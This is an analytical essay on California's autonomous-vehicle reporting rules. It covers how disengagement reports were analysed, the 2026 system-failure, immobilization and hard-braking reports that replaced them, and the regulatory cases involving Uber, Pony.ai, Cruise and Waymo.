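Companies also reused their wording. Ward combined all of the DMV's files for 2023 and found that 6,584 reports contained only 312 different descriptions, because each company generally followed its own template. Khan and colleagues found 304 different descriptions among 6,562 reports for the same year (4.6 percent) and 238 among 8,216 for 2022 (2.9 percent). Bosch, a newcomer, wrote 137 of the 304 descriptions they found for 2023.

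Companies did not choose causes from a shared list, so their phrases were consistent within a company but meant little across companies, and each group of researchers sorted them differently. With a shared list, the repetition would have done no harm and might have helped, because the same fault should be described the same way each time it occurs.

Banerjee and colleagues made an early attempt to classify disengagements by cause in *Hands off the wheel in autonomous vehicles?* (2018). They matched keywords in 5,328 disengagement reports covering more than a million miles and used a voting rule to assign each report to a cause. They found that most disengagements came from the machine-learning parts of the system, in perception, decision and control. Zhang and colleagues objected that keyword matching could leave many reports without a category.

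Boggs and colleagues kept 5,731 of the 159,840 disengagements, less than 4 percent. They removed those from the two repetitive filers, those that occurred during planned tests, in parking lots or outside the car's approved conditions, and those with an indeterminate cause or initiator. Planning problems accounted for 35 percent of the remaining disengagements, software and hardware for 26 percent, perception for 21 percent, the environment and other road users for 12 percent, and control for 7 percent.

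They then used a logistic model to examine which factors made the system, rather than the driver, more likely to end autonomous mode. Later authors have had trouble relaying the results. Khan and colleagues report that human drivers initiated 75 percent of the disengagements in the sample, while Song and colleagues give 25 percent for the same study. Ward describes a finding that systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and takes it as a sign that cities pose fewer unforeseen challenges. That does not follow, because the model covers only disengagements that happened. The system's lower share on streets may only mean that drivers near pedestrians act before the software does.

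Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that could handle each new year's filings without manual sorting. They ran text recognition on years of scanned forms, had three student workers label causes and effects, and trained a language model called ELECTRA to find them in the rest. In more than 80 percent of the 14,282 reports, test drivers had initiated the disengagement, and more than 75 percent of the disengagements traced back to the automated system's perception, mapping, planning or control. Before the analysis, the team removed the entries from Apple and Uber and every description shorter than five words, which would exclude one like "Planner not ready." The results therefore reflect the companies that wrote longer descriptions.

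Ward used an algorithm to group the 312 descriptions from 2023 into eight clusters by shared vocabulary, then named the clusters based on their most common words. More than half of all reports, 3,566, fell into one cluster, "Safety Protocol Deviations". Ward attributed 1,926 of these to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Only Apple filed that many reports of any kind in 2023, so its template probably accounts for much of what looks like an industry-wide weakness.

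In a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan and colleagues read each distinct description and sorted them into seven categories. Across 2022 and 2023, prediction errors made up 24 percent of the reports with a known cause, the largest share, followed by planning errors at 21 percent. Planning fell from 30 percent of reports in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while system faults rose from 11 to 24 percent. Changes in who filed and how they worded their entries could account for much of that. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their categories mostly describe what the car did badly and seldom identify the underlying fault.

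These studies don't form a single history of causes because they use different categories. Khan and colleagues have a category for prediction, which would include a car misjudging where a cyclist is heading, but Boggs and colleagues don't. An apparent rise in prediction errors between 2018 and 2023 could therefore be due entirely to this difference in labeling.

Khan and colleagues first treated communication, meaning the automated system's interaction with other road users, as a separate function. They left it out of their final scheme because no description from 2022 or 2023 fit the category. The filings therefore give regulators no baseline for how often vehicles misinterpret one another's messages. A company could also have filed a language model's misreading of another car's warning as a "planning discrepancy", and few readers would have thought the entry unusual.

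The investigation of an October 2021 crash shows that better descriptions were possible. A driverless Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding differences could make a diagnostic check falsely indicate that the car had lost its position. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An engineer at another company can learn what to look for from that account, which the California State Assembly's paper repeats, but not from the phrase "software discrepancy." Producing the account required a crash investigation, though, and no regulator could investigate thousands of harmless takeovers in the same way.

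### Disengagements and crashes

There is little evidence that frequent disengagements predict crashes. The case for counting them rests partly on an analogy with near misses in aviation, since a driver who takes over in time may have prevented a crash.

Dixit and colleagues found that crashes rose with autonomous miles. The correlation was 0.73 for monthly figures and 0.98 for running totals, but two totals that can only grow will nearly always correlate strongly. For Google's cars alone, the monthly correlation was 0.49, and with nine crashes it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these figures relates crashes to disengagements.

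Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, analyzed triggers, contributing factors and the average distance driven before a failure, and pointed out several shortcomings in the regulations. Ward reports their best-known result as an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements, while Song and colleagues report it as one in every 178 disengagements leading to a crash. Ward's version only divides one total by another, so it doesn't imply, as the other does, that the crashes resulted from disengagements.

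The same confusion affects a figure from Banerjee and colleagues. Song and colleagues cite them as finding that 0.8 percent of disengagements led to crashes and that 23 percent of crashes involved a disengagement. But 42 crashes divided by 5,328 disengagements is 0.8 percent, so the first figure seems to include every crash in the data. If only 23 percent of the 42 crashes, or about ten, involved a disengagement, the true share is closer to 0.2 percent.

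Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself shortly beforehand, and broke each company's narrative into a sequence of events. A disengagement appeared in 24 percent of the sequences, and the next event was a collision in 68 percent of those. Because the sample contains only drives that ended in a crash, the 68 percent figure does not measure how often disengagements lead to collisions. In many of these drives, the driver may have taken over because a collision was already coming. In the most common pattern, the automated car stopped and someone hit it, with no takeover by the driver.

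Comparing Waymo with Cruise is the best test in this material of whether disengagement rates predict crash rates. Cruise's disengagement rate was about 45 percent higher than Waymo's in 2018 and 2019. Over 2015 to 2019, Song and colleagues calculated 67 crashes per million miles for Cruise and 15 for Waymo. The two periods only partly overlap, and Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, where other drivers had more opportunities to run into a hesitant car. Even so, a reader relying on disengagement rates would have expected a much smaller difference in crashes per mile.

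Comparisons with human drivers were also unreliable. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that automated cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers, a range too wide to guide any decision. Testing companies had to report every scrape, which ordinary drivers don't have to do. The automated cars also had human drivers ready to intervene, so their crash rates reflect the person and the machine together.

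### Blocked streets in San Francisco

In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city. Its letter, quoted in the California State Assembly's paper, described a series of 911 calls about automated cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. Some cars sat in a travel lane for several minutes, through many light changes, and others for hours. The incidents were concentrated downtown, on streets with buses or bicycle routes, and on the 12 percent of streets where more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes occur.

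Emergency calls are a poor way to count stopped cars. The authority thought the true number was much higher, because most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. Its map is also less reliable because a stalled car on a busy downtown street attracts more callers than one in a quiet neighborhood. Activists deliberately caused some stops in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods. But the calls established that long stops happened repeatedly, and the city had no better source.

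In August 2023, days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service around the clock, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and stopped in intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had learned of such stoppages only from social media and news reports, although the companies could see where all their cars were.

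Cruise's filing of zero disengagements for 2023 showed none of this. Extending the old form to paid service would not have fixed the gap, because a stalled car could remain in autonomous mode. The form also had no field for how long an event lasted, so a two-second takeover and a two-hour blockage would each have filled one line. It did not link events in different vehicles either, which is a serious omission for a fleet coordinated by a language model. If one fault had stopped ten cars on the same street, it would have appeared, at best, as ten separate entries filed months later.

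### What the public would not otherwise have known

Still, the companies would probably have published much less without the rule. Claims Journal called the filings a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

The mileage figures were the most dependable part of the filings because, unlike disengagements, they took little judgment to report. They also showed that many permit holders were not testing on California's public roads. Of the 60 companies that filed for 2019, 24 had done no such testing, according to Claycord's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report Nearly 2.9 Million Test Miles in California* (2020). The next year it was 33 of 63, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021), although the pandemic may explain some of the increase.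 An investor or a city official could learn from these figures that holding a permit did not mean a company had an active program.

The early filings also recorded how long drivers took to resume control after the system alerted them to a failure. Using reports from Google and Mercedes-Benz, Dixit and colleagues calculated that trained drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds across 652 events, with almost identical averages at the two companies. Delays tended to lengthen as the cars covered more miles, which they interpreted as growing trust. A decade of this data would help a regulator decide how closely people can supervise a nearly reliable machine, but the DMV dropped the measure after 2017.

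Google's first filing included more than the form required. Its drivers had taken over 69 times for safety, and the company's simulations indicated that 13 of those incidents would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. This estimate depends on Google's own simulator, but it separates near-crashes from cautious takeovers, which a disengagement count alone does not do.

Waymo later extended the idea in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Covering more than 6.1 million miles, it described every actual contact between Waymo's cars and anything else while the cars drove themselves, with or without a trained operator aboard. It also described every takeover that, in simulation, would have ended in contact if the operator had not intervened. This was far more useful for judging safety than the company's state filings. But publication was voluntary, so Waymo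 chose the period and the format, and its competitors did not have to publish anything comparable.

The filings gave researchers a dataset they could not have obtained elsewhere. Hong and colleagues point out that manufacturers treat reliability data as highly sensitive and rarely release it. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes the cleaned version of the same two years of filings in a public repository for studying failures of AI systems in general. The filings were good enough for developing statistical methods, which requires less of the data than judging whether a particular company's cars were safe.

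## The reports that replaced disengagements in 2026

The DMV's formal draft of April 2025 would have kept disengagement reports, widened them and made them monthly. It also introduced a new measure, the system failure, but only for vehicles already in public service. A year later, the department adopted rules that dropped disengagement reports and required reports of system failures during testing instead.

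### From expansion to repeal

The California DMV received 80 written comments on the draft and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. It describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reports. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, found the proposed definition too broad and asked for objective measures, quarterly filing and figures for human drivers alongside the companies' own. Kodiak, another truck developer, said disengagements were unreliable indicators of safety and wanted the state to follow the federal crash-reporting order instead. Daimler Truck wanted the DMV to rely on crash reports, police notices and safety cases, in which a company argues from evidence that its vehicles are safe enough for the road. The truck company Plus supported the industry's comments on the same points.

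California had until then barred autonomous trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads, so these companies were objecting to reports they had never had to file there for their heavy trucks. Their main argument was still reasonable, and the department adopted it. It agreed that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures "all capture similar scenarios" in which the automated system stops driving. Disengagements have the weakest connection with safety of the three, because test drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons. The department did not go as far as Kodiak and Daimler wanted, because it kept regular reports of failures that end without a crash.

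The California DMV also had a more practical reason to end disengagement reports. Replying to a commenter who found the rules too heavy, it listed the move among the changes it had made "to reduce burden". The DMV published its revisions in December 2025 and January 2026. The template for reporting system failures is dated December 2025, so the switch probably came with the first revision.

The case for repeal is weakest in its claim that the three measures overlap. Test drivers initiated most of the disengagements in the old filings. A driver who grabs the wheel because the car is about to pull out in front of a truck may well do so while every part of the system is still running. Neither replacement measure is certain to include that event, and such events were the best reason for having the old reports.

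Some commenters wanted more reporting. Two members of the public proposed a strike system that would record close calls a car had proved unable to handle, or a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. The department called a fixed count "rigid" and said a strike system belonged to enforcement designed around individual drivers. That is a fair objection to the three-accident limit, which a large fleet would reach sooner than a small one with the same crash rate, but it doesn't address the more modest proposal to record close calls. The department also declined to require analysis of weather-related incidents, which LiveRoad Analytics had requested. It acknowledged more than twenty other letters opposing the rules as a whole but did not respond to them, because it considered them general opposition.

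The companies also persuaded the California DMV to drop a draft requirement that they submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to their core safety information. Commenters had said it was unclear what "material" meant. The department still requires an amended deployment permit for changes such as new territory, new types of road or a much higher top speed, but a new software model is not on the list. So a company could probably replace the language model that coordinates its fleet without telling the department in advance.

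The final rules set up these regular duties, along with a new kind of police notice:

| Report | Trigger | Testing fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because of a malfunction | Monthly, drivered permits | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle is stuck in an active lane | Monthly, driverless permits | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
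| Mileage | Any driving in autonomous mode | Monthly, both permits | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Measured braking on roads posted at 35 mph or more | Monthly, both permits | None |
| Crash | Same as the federal order | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees an alleged traffic violation | 72 hours after receipt | 72 hours after receipt |

### System failures

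Section 227.56 requires companies with a drivered testing permit to report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". The definition also mentions situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

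Each entry gives the date, time, location and cause. The coordinates run to four decimal places, which is precise to roughly ten meters. For the cause, companies must now use a fixed set of categories, something the old form never had:

- a type of software issue
- a type of hardware issue
- the actions of other road users
- weather
- road surface or traffic conditions
- construction
- loss of communication
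- other emergencies
- collisions

As before, they must add a description in plain language.

A shared list should make companies' filings easier to compare, but this one mixes causes with consequences, since a collision is more often the result of a failure than its cause. The software category is also broad, and unless the department presses for detail, companies may fill it with entries as vague as "software discrepancy". If a car acts on a message its language model has misread, that failure would presumably go under software too, since the car has not lost communication. The section does not require the vehicle's identification number or software version, so a reader could not tell whether ten failures came from one car or ten, or whether they began with an update.

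The reports are at least prompt, due on the first business day on or after the fifteenth of the following month. The report of a failure on December 1, 2026 must reach the department by January 15, 2027. Under the old yearly calendar, it would have been due almost a year later.

The section also addresses one way companies may have lowered their counts. They must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended, so a company can no longer leave out a failure because the car would have missed a cyclist in simulation. But this rule applies only to events that already count as system failures. A company can still replay a takeover in simulation, conclude that the software worked as designed, and decide that no malfunction occurred.

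Deciding whether a conventional fault is a malfunction is fairly easy. A dead sensor or a crashed process leaves traces in the logs, and two engineers who read them will usually agree. The word "malfunction" is much harder to apply to a neural network. Suppose a language model describes a flagger's stop signal as a friendly wave, and the car starts to roll forward before a person takes over. Every component has worked as designed, but the result is wrong. The rule's phrase about degraded driving supports reporting the takeover, while the words "malfunction" and "sustained" support leaving it out, particularly if the car drove well for the rest of the day. A company could defend either reading. Companies therefore still classify their own failures under the new rule, but they now judge what counts as broken instead of what safety "requires".

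In the invented week of six takeovers, a strict company would have reported four under the old rule. Under the new one, it would report the dropped link to the backup computer and perhaps the staged camera fault. It would leave out the wobbling cyclist unless it found a malfunction. It would also leave out the handover at the edge of the approved area, which the definitions treat as separate from a system failure. The drift toward oncoming traffic would still be missing if the car in paid service was a Level 4 robotaxi, because the equivalent report for deployed vehicles covers only Level 3.

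### Immobilized vehicles

The immobilization report addresses the kind of blockage that San Francisco complained about in 2023. The California State Assembly defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless vehicle cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or a human must drive it, on site or remotely. The stop has no minimum duration. Holders of driverless testing permits file the report monthly, by the same mid-month deadline as system failure reports.

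This is the most detailed of the new forms. The California DMV asks for the time, the coordinates, the vehicle identification number, the speed limit and the number of minutes before a human drove the vehicle. The company states what it tried first (the automated system, remote assistance or something else) and how the vehicle left the lane, for example under tow or with a first responder at the wheel. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks. Aurora had objected that "blocking" an emergency vehicle was a subjective test, but the department kept it.

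The form does not require a reason for the stop, so the routine data will show where each vehicle stopped and for how long, but not why. The department can request an explanation afterwards. The routine data is enough for a city that wants to know which streets are most affected, but it is a poor basis for learning how the technology fails.

It is also unclear whether a stop counts as an immobilization if a remote assistant resolves it. Under the definition, an immobilization ends when the vehicle is retrieved or a human drives it. Yet the form's list of ways to move the vehicle includes a command from a remote assistant, who by definition does not drive. If a car blocks a lane for forty minutes, receives advice and drives away by itself, one company might report it and another might not. Their counts could differ widely in a citywide event such as the San Francisco power outage of December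 2025, when stopped Waymo cars ultimately completed their trips, according to the Assembly's paper.

The last field is the only one in any of the reports that concerns several vehicles at once. The company must say whether more than one of its vehicles became immobilized at the same time and blocked a travel lane within 50 meters of each other. Two robotaxis stuck facing each other in an alley would qualify, as would a row of cars stuck at a dark traffic signal.

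The field can miss a common-cause failure. If a central language model sends a bad instruction to twenty cars spread across a city, each may stop several hundred meters from the next, and the company could correctly answer "no" twenty times. The field also covers only vehicles of the same manufacturer, so it would miss two companies' cars that failed together because they ran the same supplier's model. An analyst could find some of these failures by using the times and coordinates to look for stops that began within the same few minutes, which would be a real improvement on the old yearly files. But a network outage or a street festival could also cause twenty simultaneous stops, and without a reported cause or software version, the analyst could not tell which had happened.

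### Hard braking and mileage

Braking reports, under section 227.66, apply to both kinds of testing permit and depend on measurement alone. A company must report any braking by the automated system that meets all of these conditions:

- the speed falls by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph)
- the deceleration exceeds 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
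- the road has a posted limit of 35 mph or higher

If a car traveling at 35 mph brakes at a steady 6 meters per second squared for half a second, it slows only to about 28 mph, but the event counts. Braking from the same speed at 4.9 meters per second squared does not count, even if the car brakes to a stop, which takes just over three seconds. Neither event would count on a street with a 30 mph speed limit.

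Hard braking is worth measuring because other drivers run into cars that stop without warning. The California State Assembly cites research in which 58 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That research concerned crashes at intersections, so the figure may not hold for other roads. In 2023 federal regulators began investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars after several rear-end collisions. They closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software.

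The California DMV raised the threshold and added the speed limit in response to comments, reasoning that a low threshold would fill the reports with sensible stops and mislead the public. Unexpected braking is also more dangerous at higher speeds. As a result, the reports omit slower city streets, where a robotaxi is likely to spend much of its time.

For each braking event, companies report the time, coordinates, vehicle identification number, size of the speed drop and hardest braking over any half second. They also report the distance to whatever triggered the braking, how fast the car was closing on it, and the type of object the system perceived: another vehicle, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, an object on the road, a roadside object or "no recognized object". The last answer is probably the most useful in the new reports, because a cluster of them would point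 to cars that brake for nothing, and companies must report these events without having to admit a malfunction. A car that brakes because another vehicle's language model sent it a false warning would presumably be put in the same group, since the form has no category for messages.

The draft would also have required a full account of the contributing factors and the remedy for each event. The department dropped this requirement because people would have had to review events by hand. Reports are due by the thirtieth of the following month, a rule that gives no valid date for January's events because February has no thirtieth day.

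Mileage reports, under section 227.60, give the miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode, separated by permit. They are due in the middle of the following month. As under the old rule, companies do not break the miles down by type of road. This omission matters more under the new rule because braking events count only on roads posted at 35 mph or more. A fair rate would divide those events by the miles driven on those roads, but the state collects only the total. If a company moved its test cars from downtown streets to freeways, its braking rate could rise simply because braking events would count on more of its miles.

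### What deployed fleets must file

The 2026 rules require more reporting from companies with deployment permits. The California DMV now requires quarterly reports of immobilizations from Level 4 and 5 fleets and quarterly mileage reports from all companies. Companies must also send the state the full crash reports they make to federal regulators, even if the federal government rescinds its order requiring those reports. When a company reports a safety defect to federal regulators, it must send the state a copy the same day.

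For Level 3 vehicles, the company reports system failures in which the person in the driver's seat took over. Makers of privately owned cars may leave out the time, place and identification number of each event to protect their customers' privacy.

A robotaxi service such as Waymo's reports stuck vehicles, miles and crashes. It does not report system failures, because nobody sits in the driver's seat, and it does not regularly report hard braking. A company must submit a year of braking data when it first applies for a deployment permit, but the monthly reporting requirement applies to testing permits. The burden of reporting is a weak reason for this omission, since the car's sensors can detect hard braking automatically. A deployed fleet also drives far more miles, so a rare fault has more chances to show up.

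### Police notices and information requests

Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. (The Assembly's paper gives January 1, but the date in the adopted text is July 1.) The notice records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it with the registration papers in the vehicle or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the department.

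The company must then forward the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. Manufacturers persuaded the department to count the deadline from when they receive the notice instead of when the officer issues it. A company that never receives a notice has no duty to forward it, but must keep its contact details accurate.

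These notices apply to both testing and deployment, and they do not depend on a company's judgment about its own software. But an officer has to be present, so a wrong turn on an empty street at three in the morning will go unrecorded, and the number of notices will partly reflect where the police are.

The department can also send a preliminary information notice to get early facts about an incident, or a request for information to get a fuller account. A credible report from the public or on a "publicly accessible" platform is enough for the preliminary notice, so a resident's video can start an inquiry. The department may ask for every incident of the same type, all the contributing factors, video, the software version and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. It can suspend the permit if the holder fails to respond.

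This power is the closest the rules come to requiring an explanation of why a vehicle failed. Its weakness is the lack of fixed deadlines. The draft gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice and ten days to answer a request, but the final text calls for a good-faith effort within a reasonable time, which the department can shorten in an emergency. The department can also obtain only the records that exist. California requires a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, but the information-request sections do not require companies to keep a language model's messages or reasoning text in case the department requests them.

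### Driverless cars that keep moving

Suppose a dispatcher built on a language model misreads a roadworks notice and sends ten driverless robotaxis the wrong way down a one-way street at 20 mph. Oncoming drivers swerve to avoid them. There are no collisions, and the robotaxis reach the far end and continue their trips.

No failure report would follow. A system failure report requires a person in the driver's seat to take over, and there was none. The cars never got stuck, so there was no immobilization to report. They did not crash or brake hard. The street was also too slow for a braking report, which a deployed fleet would not file anyway. Of the routine filings, only the mileage report would include the drive, and it would count the distance as ordinary autonomous driving. The state would learn of the event if an officer saw it or someone complained.

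The old rule would not have covered this either, because nobody switched the system off. The loss is clearer in drivered testing. A test driver would have grabbed the wheel, and the old rule's safety ground would have required the company to report that takeover whatever the cause. Under the new rule, the company can ask whether anything malfunctioned. It could also argue that the mistake was in the choice of waypoints, which the definition of the driving task excludes.

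California's forms can also miss failures that a driverless car handles safely. If the car's system breaks down and it pulls over to the curb as designed, the company has no immobilization to report because the car is not in an active lane. An aviation regulator, by contrast, would want to know about an engine that shut down in flight even if the plane landed safely.

### The first filings

The monthly reports became mandatory on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect on April 28. The system failure, immobilization and mileage reports for September, the first full month, were due on October 15, and those for October were due on November 16.

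Deployed fleets began reporting with the quarter from July to September. Their reports are due on the last day of each quarter, so the first was due on September 30. If a car got stuck that evening, its operator would have had only a few hours to file, and it is unclear from the text whether such an event can wait for the next report. By early December the department should have had two full months of data from testing and one quarter from paid service.

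The reporting sections of the California DMV's testing and deployment rules do not require publication of the new reports, so the public has no guarantee of seeing any of them. The department announced the disengagement filings every year and could do the same with these. If it does not, a researcher can request them under the California Public Records Act. Companies may mark material as confidential business information, including trade secrets, if they justify each redaction and supply a redacted copy. The researcher may receive only that copy.

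## What happened when companies withheld or disputed information

By June 2026 the DMV had taken action against only two makers of autonomous vehicles, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly. That count excludes Uber, which had no testing permit to lose because it refused to apply for one in 2016, and Waymo, whose driverless cars the department ordered off the state's freeways five months after the count. There is no sign that a disengagement report prompted any of these four cases.

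### Uber's cars without a permit

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee in the driver's seat. It had no testing permit and argued that it did not need one. California law covered technology that could drive a car without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber said its cars could not yet do that. By this reasoning, no company would have needed a permit to test an unfinished system with a driver on board, even though most permits were for that kind of testing.

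The DMV learned of the launch from Uber's own publicity rather than from a report, and told the company to stop the same day. Uber continued for a week, until the department revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, and then moved its program to Arizona. It obtained a California permit in March 2017. The broader definition in *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California DMV's 2026 rules, makes Uber's argument harder to defend. The order also lists media reports among the evidence the department may use.

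On the first day of the San Francisco launch, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light. Uber blamed the employee at the wheel. Two months later, The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that the car had been driving itself. A permit would have required Uber to report disengagements, but it would have had none to report here if the employee never switched the system off.

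In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, a state that did not collect disengagement reports. The Times then reported that Uber had been struggling there to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. Publishing such a low figure might have led officials to ask questions, even allowing for differences in how companies counted. But California's rule would not have produced one in time. New permit holders had a long first reporting period, so Uber's first report was not due until January 2019, more than nine months after Herzberg's death.

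### Pony.ai's crash report

The Pony.ai case is the best evidence that a mandatory report can lead to quick action. Its driverless test car crashed in Fremont on October 28, 2021, injuring nobody and involving no other vehicle. Pony.ai reported the collision to the DMV, as the testing rules required, and the department suspended its driverless permit 22 days after the crash, on November 19.

The federal investigation that traced the crash to rounding errors led to a recall of three vehicles in March 2022. NHTSA did not require Pony.ai to take them off the road permanently, because the company had corrected the code immediately after the crash, according to the Assembly's paper.

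However, the requirement to report depended on the collision. If the car's system had shut down on a straight, empty road and the car had rolled safely to a stop, the fault would have appeared only in Pony.ai's next annual filing, as one disengagement described in whatever words the company chose.

Pony.ai lost its permit to test with drivers in 2022 after the DMV reviewed its renewal application and found violations on the driving records of some of its test drivers. The DMV licenses drivers, so it already had these records and did not need the company to disclose them. It reinstated the permit at the end of the year. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

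### Cruise's account of October 2, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

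Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its own conduct. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents and published its findings in January 2024. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In those meetings, staff played video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, because they expected officials to see it in the video. According to the firm, internet problems probably kept officials in some of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly.

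| Agency | Cruise's first account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Video on October 3, with no mention of the dragging | Immediate suspension of both driverless permits, October 24, 2023 |
| CPUC | Phone call on October 3 that left out the dragging | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Video on October 3, then written crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million, September 2024 |
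| US Department of Justice | None: it prosecuted the false report to NHTSA | $500,000, November 2024 |

Cruise and the DMV disagreed about how much of the video the department had seen. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that the footage shown on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. The department had learned from another government agency that the car then moved again, asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The Assembly's paper mentions claims that the company paused the video before the dragging began.

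Quinn Emanuel accepted Cruise's claim that it had tried to show the full video, and found no intent to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise was paying the firm, so its more favorable conclusions call for caution. But the finding about the 100 employees was very damaging, which makes the report hard to dismiss as a whitewash.

Nobody from Cruise told the DMV in plain words that the car had dragged a woman along the street, and neither side contested this. That omission matters more than the dispute over whether the full video played. Even if it did, Cruise had left officials to notice the most important fact about the crash for themselves during a video call.

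The CPUC waited longer than the DMV. Its staff asked Cruise for information within days of the crash but did not see the full footage until more than two weeks after it. Cruise later offered to settle the commission's case for $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500.

The federal penalties were for written reports. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to describe what happened, and Cruise's first submissions described the impact but not what the car did next. In a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets their conditions, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. A report can therefore be false because of what it omits, even when every statement in it is accurate. This would also matter if a company described a car's maneuver correctly but left out the message from another vehicle that caused it.

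### The price of an incomplete account

The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fines alone would have been a weak deterrent. Losing the permits hurt the company far more. Cruise recalled its software, its chief executive resigned, and the company never regained permission to operate without a driver.

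No one can say how much of this was punishment for poor disclosure. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it considered the cars unsafe and partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dragging would probably have led to some restriction even if Cruise had described it fully on the first morning.

Pony.ai also lost its driverless permit 22 days after its crash, although the crash injured nobody and no agency accused the company of hiding anything. Two cases are too few to establish how the DMV treats candor, but there is no sign in them that prompt disclosure protects a permit. Pony.ai's clearest benefit from honesty was avoiding the fines and the criminal case.

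Under the 2026 testing rules, California's DMV can suspend a company's testing permit if the company fails to answer an information request, or fails to answer "in the time or manner specified". The rules do not list a misleading answer as a separate ground for suspension. The DMV could probably use a broader provision, which covers any act or omission that makes a company's testing unreasonably risky. An explicit ground would be easier to enforce, because the DMV would have to prove only that the answer was misleading, not also that the vehicles were dangerous.

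### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo's problem with construction zones began on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, Arizona. Five more such events followed on April 19. The company's safety committee began reviewing them the next day, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

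Four weeks later, on May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times, 2026). Their software presumably failed in the same way, which would make this a common-cause failure. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video, posted by a passenger, of one car speeding through the cones and past police.

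Within days, Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, SFist (2026) reported. Waymo decided on June 8 to recall its software and notified the federal government on June 12. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo returned to freeways in late July and early August with updated software that included "advanced scene recognition".

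The repair did not work well enough. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, weaving across the lanes to slow traffic behind them, when a Waymo car tried to get past. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A department spokesperson told KQED that the encounter with the highway patrol also contributed to the decision (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

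Under the 2026 rules, an imminent hazard is a condition that makes severe injury substantially likely if the DMV waits until it has finished investigating, even if nobody has been hurt. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but it can suspend one immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing within 60 days.

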